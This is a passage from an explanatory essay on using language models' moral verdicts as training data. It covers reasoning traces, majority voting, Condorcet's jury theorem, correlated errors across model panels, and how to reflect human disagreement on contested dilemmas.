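If thinking seldom changes the verdict, it might still improve the reasons. *MoReBench* is the largest attempt to grade them. It contains 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria, written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something a good response must do, to −3, for something it must not do. A model then checks the response against each criterion, and it matched the experts' own grading about as well as the experts matched each other. In effect, the score is

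$$s = 100 \times \frac{\sum_j |p_j|\, m_j}{\sum_j |p_j|}$$

where $p_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 if the response meets a desirable criterion or avoids an undesirable one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the tea quarrel had three criteria: mentioning the girlfriend's fear of confiding in him (+3), weighing his worry against her choice (+2), and advising him to secretly make her decaf (−2). A trace that mentions her fear but does no weighing, and does not suggest the decaf, would score 5 out of 7, or 71.

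The traces of 14 reasoning models scored 55 on average. They satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 48% of those about explaining how different considerations bear on one another. The absolute scores deserve little weight because they rose so much when Zhu and Lazar had the criteria rewritten.

Chiu and colleagues also compared the trace scores with results on tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and user preference, and found correlations between −0.25 and 0.22. They suggest that logical skill in technical subjects does not carry over to moral questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, is strong at mathematics and code but met only 27% of the criteria on integrating considerations. In a dilemma about AI chess tutors, it missed that students who rely on a tutor may think less for themselves and lose more games.

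But there are more mundane explanations. Google and some other developers show only summaries of their models' traces, and Gemini's final answers met 68% of the same criteria. Large models may also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. And with 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate link. The safest conclusion is that a good mathematics score doesn't guarantee good moral reasons.

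Even a high score may reflect what *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* calls "moral ventriloquism", mature moral language without the reasoning to match.

### Giving the reasoning a structure

A developer can also tell the model how to reason. *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models* (Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens, 2025) tested 12 open models on four sets of moral questions with existing labels. Accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher when the models reasoned freely before answering than when they gave only a verdict. The gain over giving only a verdict was 3.7 points when they reasoned from a psychologist's list of basic human values and from care ethics, a theory centered on relationships and empathy. It was 7.3 points when they reasoned from first principles, starting from basic truths about the case and building up to a conclusion.

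Some of this gain may come from reading the question more carefully. One item asks whether the right to work supports or opposes rejecting a job offer at the last minute, and the label is "support". A small Llama model got it wrong when it reasoned freely, because its reasoning focused on the effect on the employer. With the first-principles prompt, it interpreted the right to work as the freedom to choose a job, not as courtesy toward employers. This improved its answer but is only weak evidence about its moral judgment.

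Huang and colleagues found a similar benefit from structure, but on average it disappeared when models had to keep to one moral theory. Six OpenAI models matched the labels on 60.8% of answers when they followed a series of steps and could use any theory. When they had to keep to one, the figure fell to 53.4%, about the same as without the steps. The 53.4% is an average over five theories, including one that treats morality as a bargain between self-interested people, so a well-chosen theory might do better.

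Chakraborty and colleagues then used the structured reasoning as training data. They fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on the reasons and verdicts of two larger models, with 70 and 123 billion parameters, and its accuracy rose on all three test sets. It improved most when the larger models had reasoned from first principles. Small models can evidently learn from the reasoning of much larger ones, but this does not show whether a model can improve by training on its own reasoning.

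### What a developer can train on

Longer thinking changes few of a model's verdicts. In Madur's test it changed between 1% and 9% of them, which would be 100 to 900 verdicts in a set of 10,000 dilemmas. Some of those changes would be due to chance, and without an answer key the developer cannot tell which of the others are improvements. A student model trained only on the verdicts would mostly learn to repeat those the generator already gives without longer thinking. If the verdicts come from a reasoning model, the student may also learn that model's tendency to favor saving more lives, which is an improvement only by some standards.

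Reasoning before answering and adding structure modestly increase a model's agreement with labels. Longer thinking may improve the model's reasons more than its verdicts, but the evidence is incomplete. Neither Madur nor Chiu and colleagues graded the same model's reasons with thinking on and off, which is the comparison a developer would most want. For now, plain longer thinking seems to produce somewhat fuller reasons for mostly the same verdicts. A written specification, or a reward for good arguments, might help more.

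The choice of text to train on also matters. In *MoReBench*, final answers scored 72 on average and traces 55, partly because the answers were longer. So a developer who wants the student to mention more of what matters should keep the full answer, not only the trace. Traces can still help identify unsettled cases. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that when reasoning models rechecked their conclusions under all three versions of the instructions, their verdicts agreed across the versions only 38% of the time, compared with 76% when they never rechecked. For unsettled dilemmas, an answer that sets out both sides may be better to train on than a firm verdict.

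Answers can also vary with the wording of the prompt and the day it is sent. GPT-4o's rate of yes answers to one trolley prompt fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, although Himmelreich had changed nothing. A developer who collects every answer with one prompt on one day could easily train the student on a chance result like this, so it is worth using several wordings and collecting answers on several days. The training examples should also put the reasons before the verdict. Otherwise the student will learn to give its verdict first, and the reasons it then writes cannot affect that verdict.

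## Voting over repeated verdicts from one model

A single answer from a model is partly a matter of chance, so a developer can ask the same question many times and keep the most frequent answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced this practice for language models and called it self-consistency. The model reasons step by step and ends with a final answer. The developer repeats this $m$ times with random sampling, sets the reasoning aside and counts the final answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$:

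$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

The term $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 otherwise, so $\hat{a}$ is the answer with the most votes. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B model solved 74.4% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 56.5% when it wrote one solution and always chose the most likely next token.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this works because different lines of correct reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can then help even a model that is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over seven wrong numbers. Each wrong number gets only 10%, so the right one wins. If the same model were right 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question,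 the right answer would lose, because all of the other 70% would go to the one wrong answer.

Moral verdicts are usually more like yes-or-no questions, where any two wrong answers must be the same. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) found that, for a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode off, two wrong answers to the same question matched 38% of the time on competition mathematics and 65% on four-option science questions. Switching on the reasoning mode raised the figures to 51% and 77%, which makes voting less useful on the questions the model finds hard. But reasoning also reduced the share of hard questions, those on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14% across two model sizes and five benchmarks.

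When the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "unacceptable", mistakes can't be split among several wrong answers, so voting works only if the model gives the right verdict more often than the wrong one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority is likely to be right. A group votes on two options, one of which is correct, and the voters meet two conditions:

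- **Competence:** each voter is right with the same probability $p$, which is greater than one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right makes no difference to the chance that another is.

For an odd number of voters $n$, the probability that the majority is right is then

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the probability that exactly $k$ voters are right, and the sum covers every $k$ large enough for a majority. $P_n$ rises toward 1 as the group grows. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time with 11 voters and about 98% with 101.

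Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, give a short proof that $P_n$ rises. Two extra voters can change the result only if the original group was split by a single vote. If the majority was wrong by one vote, two right votes rescue it. If it was right by one vote, two wrong votes overturn it. With $n = 2m+1$, the difference between these two probabilities is

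$$P_{n+2} - P_n = \binom{n}{m}\,[p(1-p)]^{m+1}\,(2p-1)$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half. When $p$ is below one half, each extra pair of voters makes the majority less reliable. Eleven voters who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority about 25% of the time.

### From 69% to 70%

Voting over repeated samples from one model does not improve accuracy like this across a set of dilemmas, because the model is more reliable on some dilemmas than on others. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.9 on the 70% of dilemmas that are easy for the model, and with probability 0.2 on the other 30%, which are misleading. A single sample is then right $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 69\%$ of the time.

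| Samples in the vote | Right on easy dilemmas | Right on misleading dilemmas | Right overall | Independent voters who are each right 69% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 97% | 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 11 | 100% | 1% | 70% | 91% |
| In the limit | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

With enough samples, the vote returns the model's most frequent verdict on each dilemma, which is right on every easy dilemma and wrong on every misleading one. Out of 100 single verdicts, voting corrects 7 wrong ones on easy dilemmas and overturns 6 right ones on misleading dilemmas, for a net gain of one right verdict.

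Accuracy peaks at 71.2% with three samples, because at first the vote corrects more verdicts on the easy dilemmas than it spoils on the misleading ones. After that, few mistakes on the easy dilemmas remain, and further samples mostly spoil right verdicts on the misleading ones. *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found that the accuracy of real systems also often doesn't rise steadily with the number of samples, and attributed this to the same mixture of easy and hard questions. The mixture also determines whether voting helps. If only 60% of the dilemmas were easy, voting would lower accuracy from 62% to 60%.

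Consistency rises from 78% to 100%, while accuracy rises by only one percentage point. Two samples agree on an easy dilemma with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$ and on a misleading one with probability $0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.68$, which averages 78% across the dilemmas. A student that perfectly learns the majority answers always agrees with itself, so its consistency is 100%.

Which of Condorcet's conditions fails depends on whether you pick the dilemma at random or hold it fixed. If you pick it at random, each sample is competent, since it is right 69% of the time, but the samples are not independent. When one sample is wrong, the dilemma is probably a misleading one, and another sample is right only 36% of the time. If you hold the dilemma fixed, the samples are independent draws, but on 30% of dilemmas they are not competent. Dietrich (2008) argues that, in general, no single notion of probability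 justifies both of the theorem's conditions at once.

In *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) observed the same pattern in 13 open models on five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. Going from 2 samples to 30 improved the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 to 1.3 points. Yet the chance that at least one of 30 samples was right was 5 to 20 points higher than the accuracy of a single sample, so the right answer often appeared among the samples without being the most common one.

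They summarize the effect with a correlation, $\rho$, and an effective number of voters:

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p_k)}{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}, \qquad N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $p_k$ is the chance that a sample is right on question $k$, and $\bar{p}$ is its average over all questions. The samples never influence each other, so $\rho$ measures only how much the questions vary in difficulty for the model. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent voters that would average out as much random variation as $N$ samples. In the example with dilemmas, $\rho$ is 0.48, so even an unlimited number of samples is equivalent to about two independent voters. The 13 models had an average $\rho$ of 0.78. At that value, 30 samples are equivalent to about 1.3 independent voters.

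Voting can also raise a model's average accuracy while lowering its accuracy on many individual questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples from each of two small models on 198 graduate-level science questions. Voting raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% but made it less likely to be right on 56.6% of the questions. It raised Llama-3-8B's average from 27.3% to 31.3% but made it less likely to be right on 65.7% of the questions.

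Strong agreement was not a sign of a right answer either. On the questions where each model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. These were small models facing very hard questions, so the damage would probably be smaller with a leading model on everyday dilemmas. The result is still a reason not to treat a lopsided vote as a substitute for an answer key.

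### Jurors who share the same evidence

Condorcet's theorem seems too optimistic for real juries as well. Suppose the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime, and every juror concludes that the person must have been there. Adding jurors will not correct the mistake. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, built this possibility into the theorem. In their version, the truth about the defendant influences the votes through the evidence, rather than directly as in Condorcet's.

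This breaks the independence condition. Imagine you know that the defendant is guilty, and the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". You would infer that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to vote "not guilty" too. If the jurors were independent in Condorcet's sense, the ten votes would give you no information about the eleventh.

Dietrich and List also redefine competence. A competent juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would, someone who draws the best possible conclusion from the evidence without knowing the truth. If the evidence points to the truth with probability $q$, and each juror reads it ideally with the same probability $p$, a majority is right with probability

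$$q\,P_n + (1-q)(1-P_n)$$

where $P_n$ is Condorcet's formula. As the jury grows, this approaches $q$. If $q$ is 90% and $p$ is 80%, a single juror is right 74% of the time, 11 jurors are right 89% of the time, and no jury can do better than 90%.

Even a unanimous verdict may leave reasonable doubt. If guilt and innocence are equally likely before the trial and $q$ is 90%, a unanimous "guilty" vote cannot make guilt more than 90% probable, however large the jury, so a court that requires 95% could not convict.

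Samples from one model are in a similar position because they are all based on the same post. The post about the tea quarrel gives only the man's side. If he left out that his girlfriend had asked him to help her give up caffeine, drawing more samples can't recover that fact.

The samples also share the prompt's wording and layout. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions, 22.5% of verdicts on unaltered posts changed. Taking a hundred samples with one layout would not remove its influence. This is another reason to use several wordings and layouts, which should turn some of the shared error into random error that a vote can reduce.

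The weights are harder to vary. Human jurors bring different life experiences to the evidence, but every sample comes from the same training. If that training has made the model too forgiving of people who mean well, most samples will be too forgiving of the man with the tea. Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to read any body of evidence ideally, and a single model fails this condition on dilemmas that mislead it. With many samples, the vote settles on the model's usual reading instead of the ideal reading that a large jury reaches in their theorem. The main reason to include other models in a vote is that they may misread different dilemmas.

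### Competence without an answer key

Competence means being right more than half the time, which assumes that a moral verdict can be right. *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann's (2021) entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a verdict can be right by a standard people have constructed, as long as they settled it before the vote and it does not depend on the result. This does not require moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks.

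A written specification or a poll of human judges meets this requirement, but the model's own majority does not. If "right" meant "what the model usually answers", the most frequent verdict would be right by definition.

A model's competence therefore depends on the standard used to judge its verdicts. Suppose the generator clears the man with the tea in 80% of samples and finds him slightly at fault in 20%. If the standard excuses well-meant worry, each sample is right with probability 0.8, and a vote of 11 samples is right 99% of the time. If the standard gives more weight to the girlfriend's fear of confiding in him, those figures fall to 0.2 and 1%.

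Under another definition of competence, based on Dietrich and List's ideal observer, a sample would be competent if it usually reached the verdict that an ideally careful judge would reach from the same post and principles. But someone has to decide what makes a judge ideal. Dietrich and List note in their 2002 draft that even in court the ideal reading of evidence is partly normative, because the observer needs a threshold for reasonable doubt. The ideal reading of a quarrel between partners is much more normative. Two philosophers who weigh autonomy and concern differently would describe different ideal judges, and the generator might be competent by only one of their standards.

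Some dilemmas may have no single right verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva consider correctness undefined for normative judgments, so they do not treat changes in a model's verdict as noise around a true answer. When they let models answer freely instead of choosing a label, 21% of the responses to unaltered posts assigned no fault. A vote over fixed labels would hide that hesitation. If two verdicts are reasonable, choosing the more frequent one barely harms the advice, but the student may learn to treat an open question as settled.

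Voting depends on the right verdict being the most frequent one on each dilemma. A good average over a mixed set doesn't establish this, as the model that was right 69% of the time showed. A high score on cases where nearly everyone agrees, such as the friend who wants to drive home after four beers, gives little information about contested dilemmas.

### Where voting helps

Voting is useful when the right verdict is already the most likely one and the mistakes are random. One reasoning trace might misstate who asked for the tea, and another might leave out the sentence about the girlfriend's fear. These mistakes differ from sample to sample, so a majority vote usually removes them.

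Models that reason before answering seem to benefit most. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested two such models, and going from 1 sample to 30 raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other 11 models answered first and then explained briefly, and their accuracy changed by at most 1 point in either direction. One possible reason is that a long chain of reasoning leaves more room for random slips. When the researchers added randomness directly, by raising the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, its answers became more varied, but the accuracy of the vote did not change, because the extra variety came from wrong answers.

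A developer doesn't need an answer key to find out how much voting could change. If the most frequent verdict on a dilemma has probability $q_{\max}$, a vote over many samples changes a share $1 - q_{\max}$ of the single verdicts. Two samples disagree at least that often, so their disagreement rate is an upper limit on the share of verdicts that voting can change. In the example above, two samples disagree 22% of the time, and voting changes 13% of verdicts.

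This limit can be low for everyday dilemmas. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's repeated runs differed so rarely that voting could change at most about 4% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 13% of DeepSeek V3's, some of them for the worse.

These models gave the verdict before the explanation, at a fairly low temperature of 0.4, so the limit may be higher for models that reason first. But reasoning does not always produce much variety. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) let 15 models reason about utilitarian statements at a temperature of 0.5 and still found a consistent moral preference in 25 of 30 measurements.

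Voting is probably more useful for parts of a dilemma than for the final verdict. A capable model can usually tell whether the girlfriend had already made her choice, or which page of a specification covers the case, and sometimes gets these wrong by accident. Its errors are more likely to be systematic when it judges how much her fear should count against his worry.

To test whether voting improves the verdicts themselves, a developer can ask people to compare the single and majority verdicts only where they differ. For 1,000 dilemmas like those in the example, they would review about 130. If they preferred the majority verdict on 70 and the single verdict on 60, the improvement would hardly justify the extra sampling. A split of 110 to 20 would show that most of the model's errors on those dilemmas were slips.

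The size of the majority can be useful even when the vote does not improve the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that editing a post flipped a model's verdict more often when the verdict also varied more between identical runs. The correlation ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so a close vote is a rough sign of a fragile verdict. If the developer records only the majority verdict, votes of 11 to 0 and 6 to 5 produce the same training example.

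## Voting across different models

When asked about the tea, three of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's four models answered that no one was at fault, and the fourth blamed the girlfriend. A developer could count those answers as votes and train the student on the answer with the most votes.

Using different models may provide some of the independence that repeated samples lack. Models from different companies have partly different training data, and different people decided which of their answers to reward. If one model gives too much weight to good intentions and another gives too much weight to respecting choices, they should err on different dilemmas, and the rest of the panel can outvote them. The jury theorem is then more likely to apply.

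But a vote can only select a verdict that at least one model gives. None of the four models blamed the man, so no voting rule would have produced the verdict that he was slightly at fault.

### Counting the independent votes

To find out how often models err together, a developer needs some questions with trusted answers. For each model, the developer writes a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the correlation between their lists is

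$$r = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - e_1 e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}$$

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20 of 100 dilemmas. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be wrong on about 4. If they are both wrong on 12, $r$ is $(0.12 - 0.04)/0.16 = 0.5$.

The average of $r$ over all pairs then goes into the formula for the effective number of voters that Fortuna and Bertalanič applied to samples from one model, $N_{\text{eff}} = N/(1+(N-1)r)$. The formula holds because the average of $N$ votes, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2[1+(N-1)r]/N$. With $r = 0.5$, fifteen models count as about 1.9 independent votes and a hundred count as 1.98, because $N_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2. With $r = 0.1$, fifteen models would count as more than six votes, so finding models that make different mistakes helps much more than adding models.

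Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) point out in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that the effective number does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A panel of poor models with unrelated mistakes can have a high effective number and still be less accurate than one good model.

### Panels on questions with known answers

Most studies of mixed panels use non-moral tasks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families three tests of inference, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Kohli counted the majority label from 100 people as the right answer for each item. On the first test, all nine models were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent voters with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Differences in item difficulty explained at most about a third of the accuracy that the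 panels lost compared with independent voters.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority was often wrong.

| Panel | Models | Average $r$ | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best member |
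|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, first inference test | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Kohli, second inference test | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, mathematics, science and general knowledge | 5 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 83.2% | 86.8% |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | not reported | not reported | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The best member is a harsh standard for judging the vote, because a developer needs an answer key to find out which member is best. In the Colombian-law test, the 15 models averaged about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of them. Moral questions often have no answer key, and *MoReBench* found that scores in mathematics or programming are a poor guide to moral reasoning. When a developer can't tell which model is best, a vote protects against having picked a bad one, which seems to me the best argument for using a panel.

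A panel sometimes beats all its members. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes 21 combinations of model and prompt that labeled products for online shops. Their votes were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but their joint verdict was more accurate than any single judge's. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that five small models estimated quantities better together than the best of them did alone. Averaging numbers can cancel an overestimate against an underestimate, whereas a yes-or-no vote discards how far off each member was. This is a reason to have a panel rate an act's acceptability on a scale instead of only voting yes or no.

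Choosing models from different companies can help less than expected. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 correlated at 0.56 when the models picked the better response in each of 400 pairs. The correlation was 0.60 on 300 pairs from a dataset of safety preferences, which is closer to moral judgment. At these correlations, the three models were worth about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority was right on 68% of the safety pairs, slightly below their individual average of 71%.

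Weaker models can make a panel more accurate because they make different mistakes. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to a panel of six leading ones, the panel's accuracy rose from 67.3% to 71.3% on the safety pairs. It rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on the other 400 pairs, but the three leading models voting alone scored 93.3% there. The small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones on safety and much less accurate on the other pairs, so adding weaker models probably makes sense only where the stronger ones have little advantage.

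### How many votes to require

Models can vote by rules other than a simple majority. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject items that were each either good or bad. The items came from four tasks and were factual claims to check against evidence, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

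Li and Hai measure correlation differently from the formula above. They assume that each model forms a hidden score for an item, partly shared with the other models, and approves the item if the score passes a cutoff. The correlation between hidden scores, $\rho$, averaged about 0.6 for open models from different families and was usually close to 1 for repeated samples from the same model. If two models are each right 80% of the time, a $\rho$ of 0.6 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.37, close to the values in the table.

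If every model is right with probability $p$, above one half, and every pair has the same $\rho$, the error rate of an unlimited panel is

$$\varepsilon = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, this is about 14%. A single model would be wrong 20% of the time, so even an endless panel removes less than a third of the errors. In the actual votes, going from 3 models to 25 reduced the majority's errors on three tasks and slightly increased them on mathematics.

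Li and Hai then looked for the best number of approvals to require. They scored each rule by

$$\text{loss} = P(\text{reject} \mid \text{good}) + \kappa\,P(\text{accept} \mid \text{bad})$$

where $\kappa$ is larger when bad items are more common or when accepting one does more harm. A developer who uses seven models to filter training data, and who thinks a bad example does more damage than a missing good one, might require five or six approvals instead of four. Li and Hai chose the thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half. The loss was 15.7% lower than with simple majorities. About four-fifths of that improvement came from taking $\kappa$ into account, and only one-fifth from modeling the correlations.

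Their model also implies that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than approval by eight out of nine language models, if the language models err together more on bad items than on good ones. Unanimity may then be a sign that the item has triggered a shared mistake.

All four tasks have known answers. Once people have labeled some replies, a developer could set a threshold the same way for judging whether a reply follows a written specification, but has no comparable way to set one for contested verdicts.

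### Do models make the same moral mistakes?

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 on 500 short moral questions, each with two possible answers. Three people also answered each question. The models matched the human majority 88% to 89% of the time and agreed with one another 91.2% of the time, more often than the people did (88.1%).

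These figures allow a rough estimate of $r$. If two models are each wrong on about 11.4% of the questions and disagree on 8.8%, both must be wrong on about 7%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.3%. So $r$ is about 0.56, and three models give about 1.4 effective votes, almost the same as for the leading models on Hossain and colleagues' first set of pairs.

The estimate is probably somewhat too high. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of three annotators, so when two of the three chose carelessly, all the models may have been marked wrong for a sound answer. But the models' stated reasons were also alike. On questions of everyday morality, people and models picked the principles that an act violated, such as honesty or respect. The overlap between two sets of principles, from 0 for none to 1 for identical, averaged 0.69 between models,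 0.42 between people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The models seem to have a common moral outlook that people share to a lesser degree.

A vote across models would keep any bias they share. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models with a representative sample of US adults, using a theory that sorts moral concerns into foundations such as care, fairness, loyalty and authority. Most models gave more weight than the average adult to the foundations that liberals favor, and less to those that conservatives favor. Models from different developers also differed systematically, so a mixed panel could cancel part of the bias, but not the part that nearly all of them share. The study used few questions and responses, so the size of the bias is uncertain.

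### Dilemmas on which people divide

So far, "wrong" has meant disagreeing with a majority. That definition is reasonable when the minority has misread the question, but some dilemmas divide people who have read them carefully and know the facts, and a majority label doesn't record that division.

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared how people and models split on 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmItheAsshole. They rewrote the dilemmas so that models would be less likely to recognize them, and collected an average of 32 human judgments on each. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgments on it, then measured the gap between the share of people and the share of model answers that called the behavior acceptable. A gap of 0 is a perfect match.

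Russo and colleagues also tested a panel of different models, which they call a model council. It pooled the models' answers to each dilemma into a spread instead of taking a vote. The council barely improved on the best single model, OpenAI's o1. At a temperature of 1, its average gap was 0.22, compared with 0.23 for o1, and at temperature 0 both had an average gap of 0.29.

Even 0.22 is not a good score. The dilemmas were spread evenly from near ties to near unanimity, so reporting a 50–50 split on every one would score about 0.25. The models usually gave one verdict, most often "acceptable", nearly every time, so they did well on dilemmas where people agreed but badly on those that divided them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the council's gap was about 0.3.

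Russo and colleagues narrowed the gap by changing the prompts. Before each answer, they gave the model a few values, such as honesty or autonomy, drawn at random according to how often people had mentioned them on that topic. This reduced the average gap from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divisive dilemmas. The values came from the same collection of comments as the human verdicts, so the method may do less well on new topics. The result still suggests that models can argue for verdicts they rarely give, and that varying the prompt can elicit these verdicts better than using a panel of different models.

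#### Training on the spread

A developer can train on the split itself. Suppose a share $q$ of judges call an act acceptable, and the student gives that verdict with probability $p$. The usual training loss is

$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. With a 60–40 split, the student learns to answer "acceptable" 60% of the time. With a majority label, $q$ becomes 1, and training pushes the student toward giving that answer every time.

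But if ten models all approve of an act that divides people 60–40, the panel's vote is 100–0, and the student learns the same thing it would from a majority label. Judging by Russo and colleagues' results, a developer who wants the student to reflect human disagreement needs human judgments, or at least prompts built from them.

A student that matches the spread perfectly would also give inconsistent advice. Of ten people who ask about the same 60–40 dilemma, four would receive the opposite advice from the other six, purely by chance. Russo and colleagues point out that people usually see only one reply, and suggest that it present several perspectives. For training, the developer could use the spread to decide which dilemmas need such a reply and roughly how much room each side should get.

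#### Weighting the judges

Another option is to give better models more weight. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, did this for 42,501 Reddit dilemmas without an answer key. Each model scored every dilemma from 0 to 1 for acceptability under five moral theories. An algorithm estimated from the scores which acts were acceptable, then measured how clearly each model's scores separated those acts from the others. It gave the clearer models more weight and repeated the process until the estimates stopped changing. When the researchers added a fake model that answered at random, the weighted result barely changed, while a plain average changed a lot.

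The method is good at ignoring noise, but in practice it treats a model as reliable when that model's scores are close to the others'. A model that correctly flags a problem the others miss would lose influence. The algorithm also assumes the models' errors are independent, so a shared bias would make its combined scores too confident.

Yuan and colleagues then trained Llama 2 13B, the member that differed most from the panel, toward the panel's estimated probability that each act was acceptable. Its agreement with the panel, scored from 0 to 100, rose from 38 to 59 for judgments based on duties and from 42 to 50 for utilitarian ones. When the panel consisted of four Llama models that hardly agreed with one another, the same kind of training lowered the trained model's agreement with the panel. These scores measure whether the trained model has learned the consensus, and Yuan and colleagues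 say they aim for coherence rather than correctness.

A developer with an answer key can weight models by measured accuracy, but this does little to correct mistakes the models share. In Kohli's tests, weighting by accuracy and a similar standard method recovered at most 11% of what the panel lost to correlated errors, even with access to the correct answers. The choice of weights can also decide the result, giving whoever defines a good argument more say than the people voting. *Are You the A-hole?* (2026) weighted Reddit comments by the quality of their arguments, as judged by a language model, and the verdict differed from the forum's majority in 372 of 600 dilemmas.

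#### Abstaining when the panel splits

The developer can also leave out dilemmas on which the panel disagrees. On Kohli's first test, the nine models were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall. Keeping only the unanimous items would discard about two-thirds of the data, and about one in eleven of the remaining examples would still be wrong. The models should vote before they see one another's answers, because *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) found that some are far more likely than others to switch to another model's answer.

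Filtering by a panel's agreement does more harm on moral questions, because it discards the cases where the student most needs help. If the five models that Madur tested had served as a filter, they would have removed the dilemmas about the stranger on the bridge and the sale of body parts, and kept only scenarios that all five already judged alike. A student from the same group of models would learn very little from those. It would be better to send the dilemmas that split the panel to people or to a slower procedure that examines the arguments on both sides.

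## Whether discussion among models beats a plain vote

Unlike a vote, a discussion might produce a verdict that none of the models started with. Suppose one model mentions that the man with the tea kept pushing after his girlfriend had chosen, and another mentions that she no longer feels able to confide in him. A third model that reads both answers could conclude from the two points together that he was slightly at fault, even if all three had cleared him at first.

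Researchers usually call the standard procedure multi-agent debate, and each participating model an agent. It runs as follows:

1. Several models, or several copies of one model, answer the question independently.
2. Each agent receives the question again, together with its own answer and the others' answers and reasons.
3. It writes a revised answer, treating the others' answers as advice.
4. The agents repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds.
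5. The developer takes a majority vote over the last answers.

A plain vote skips steps 2 to 4, so it is the natural comparison. It also uses much less compute. Five agents that discuss a question for three rounds write 20 answers instead of five, and read a lot of text in between.

### Debate before a judge

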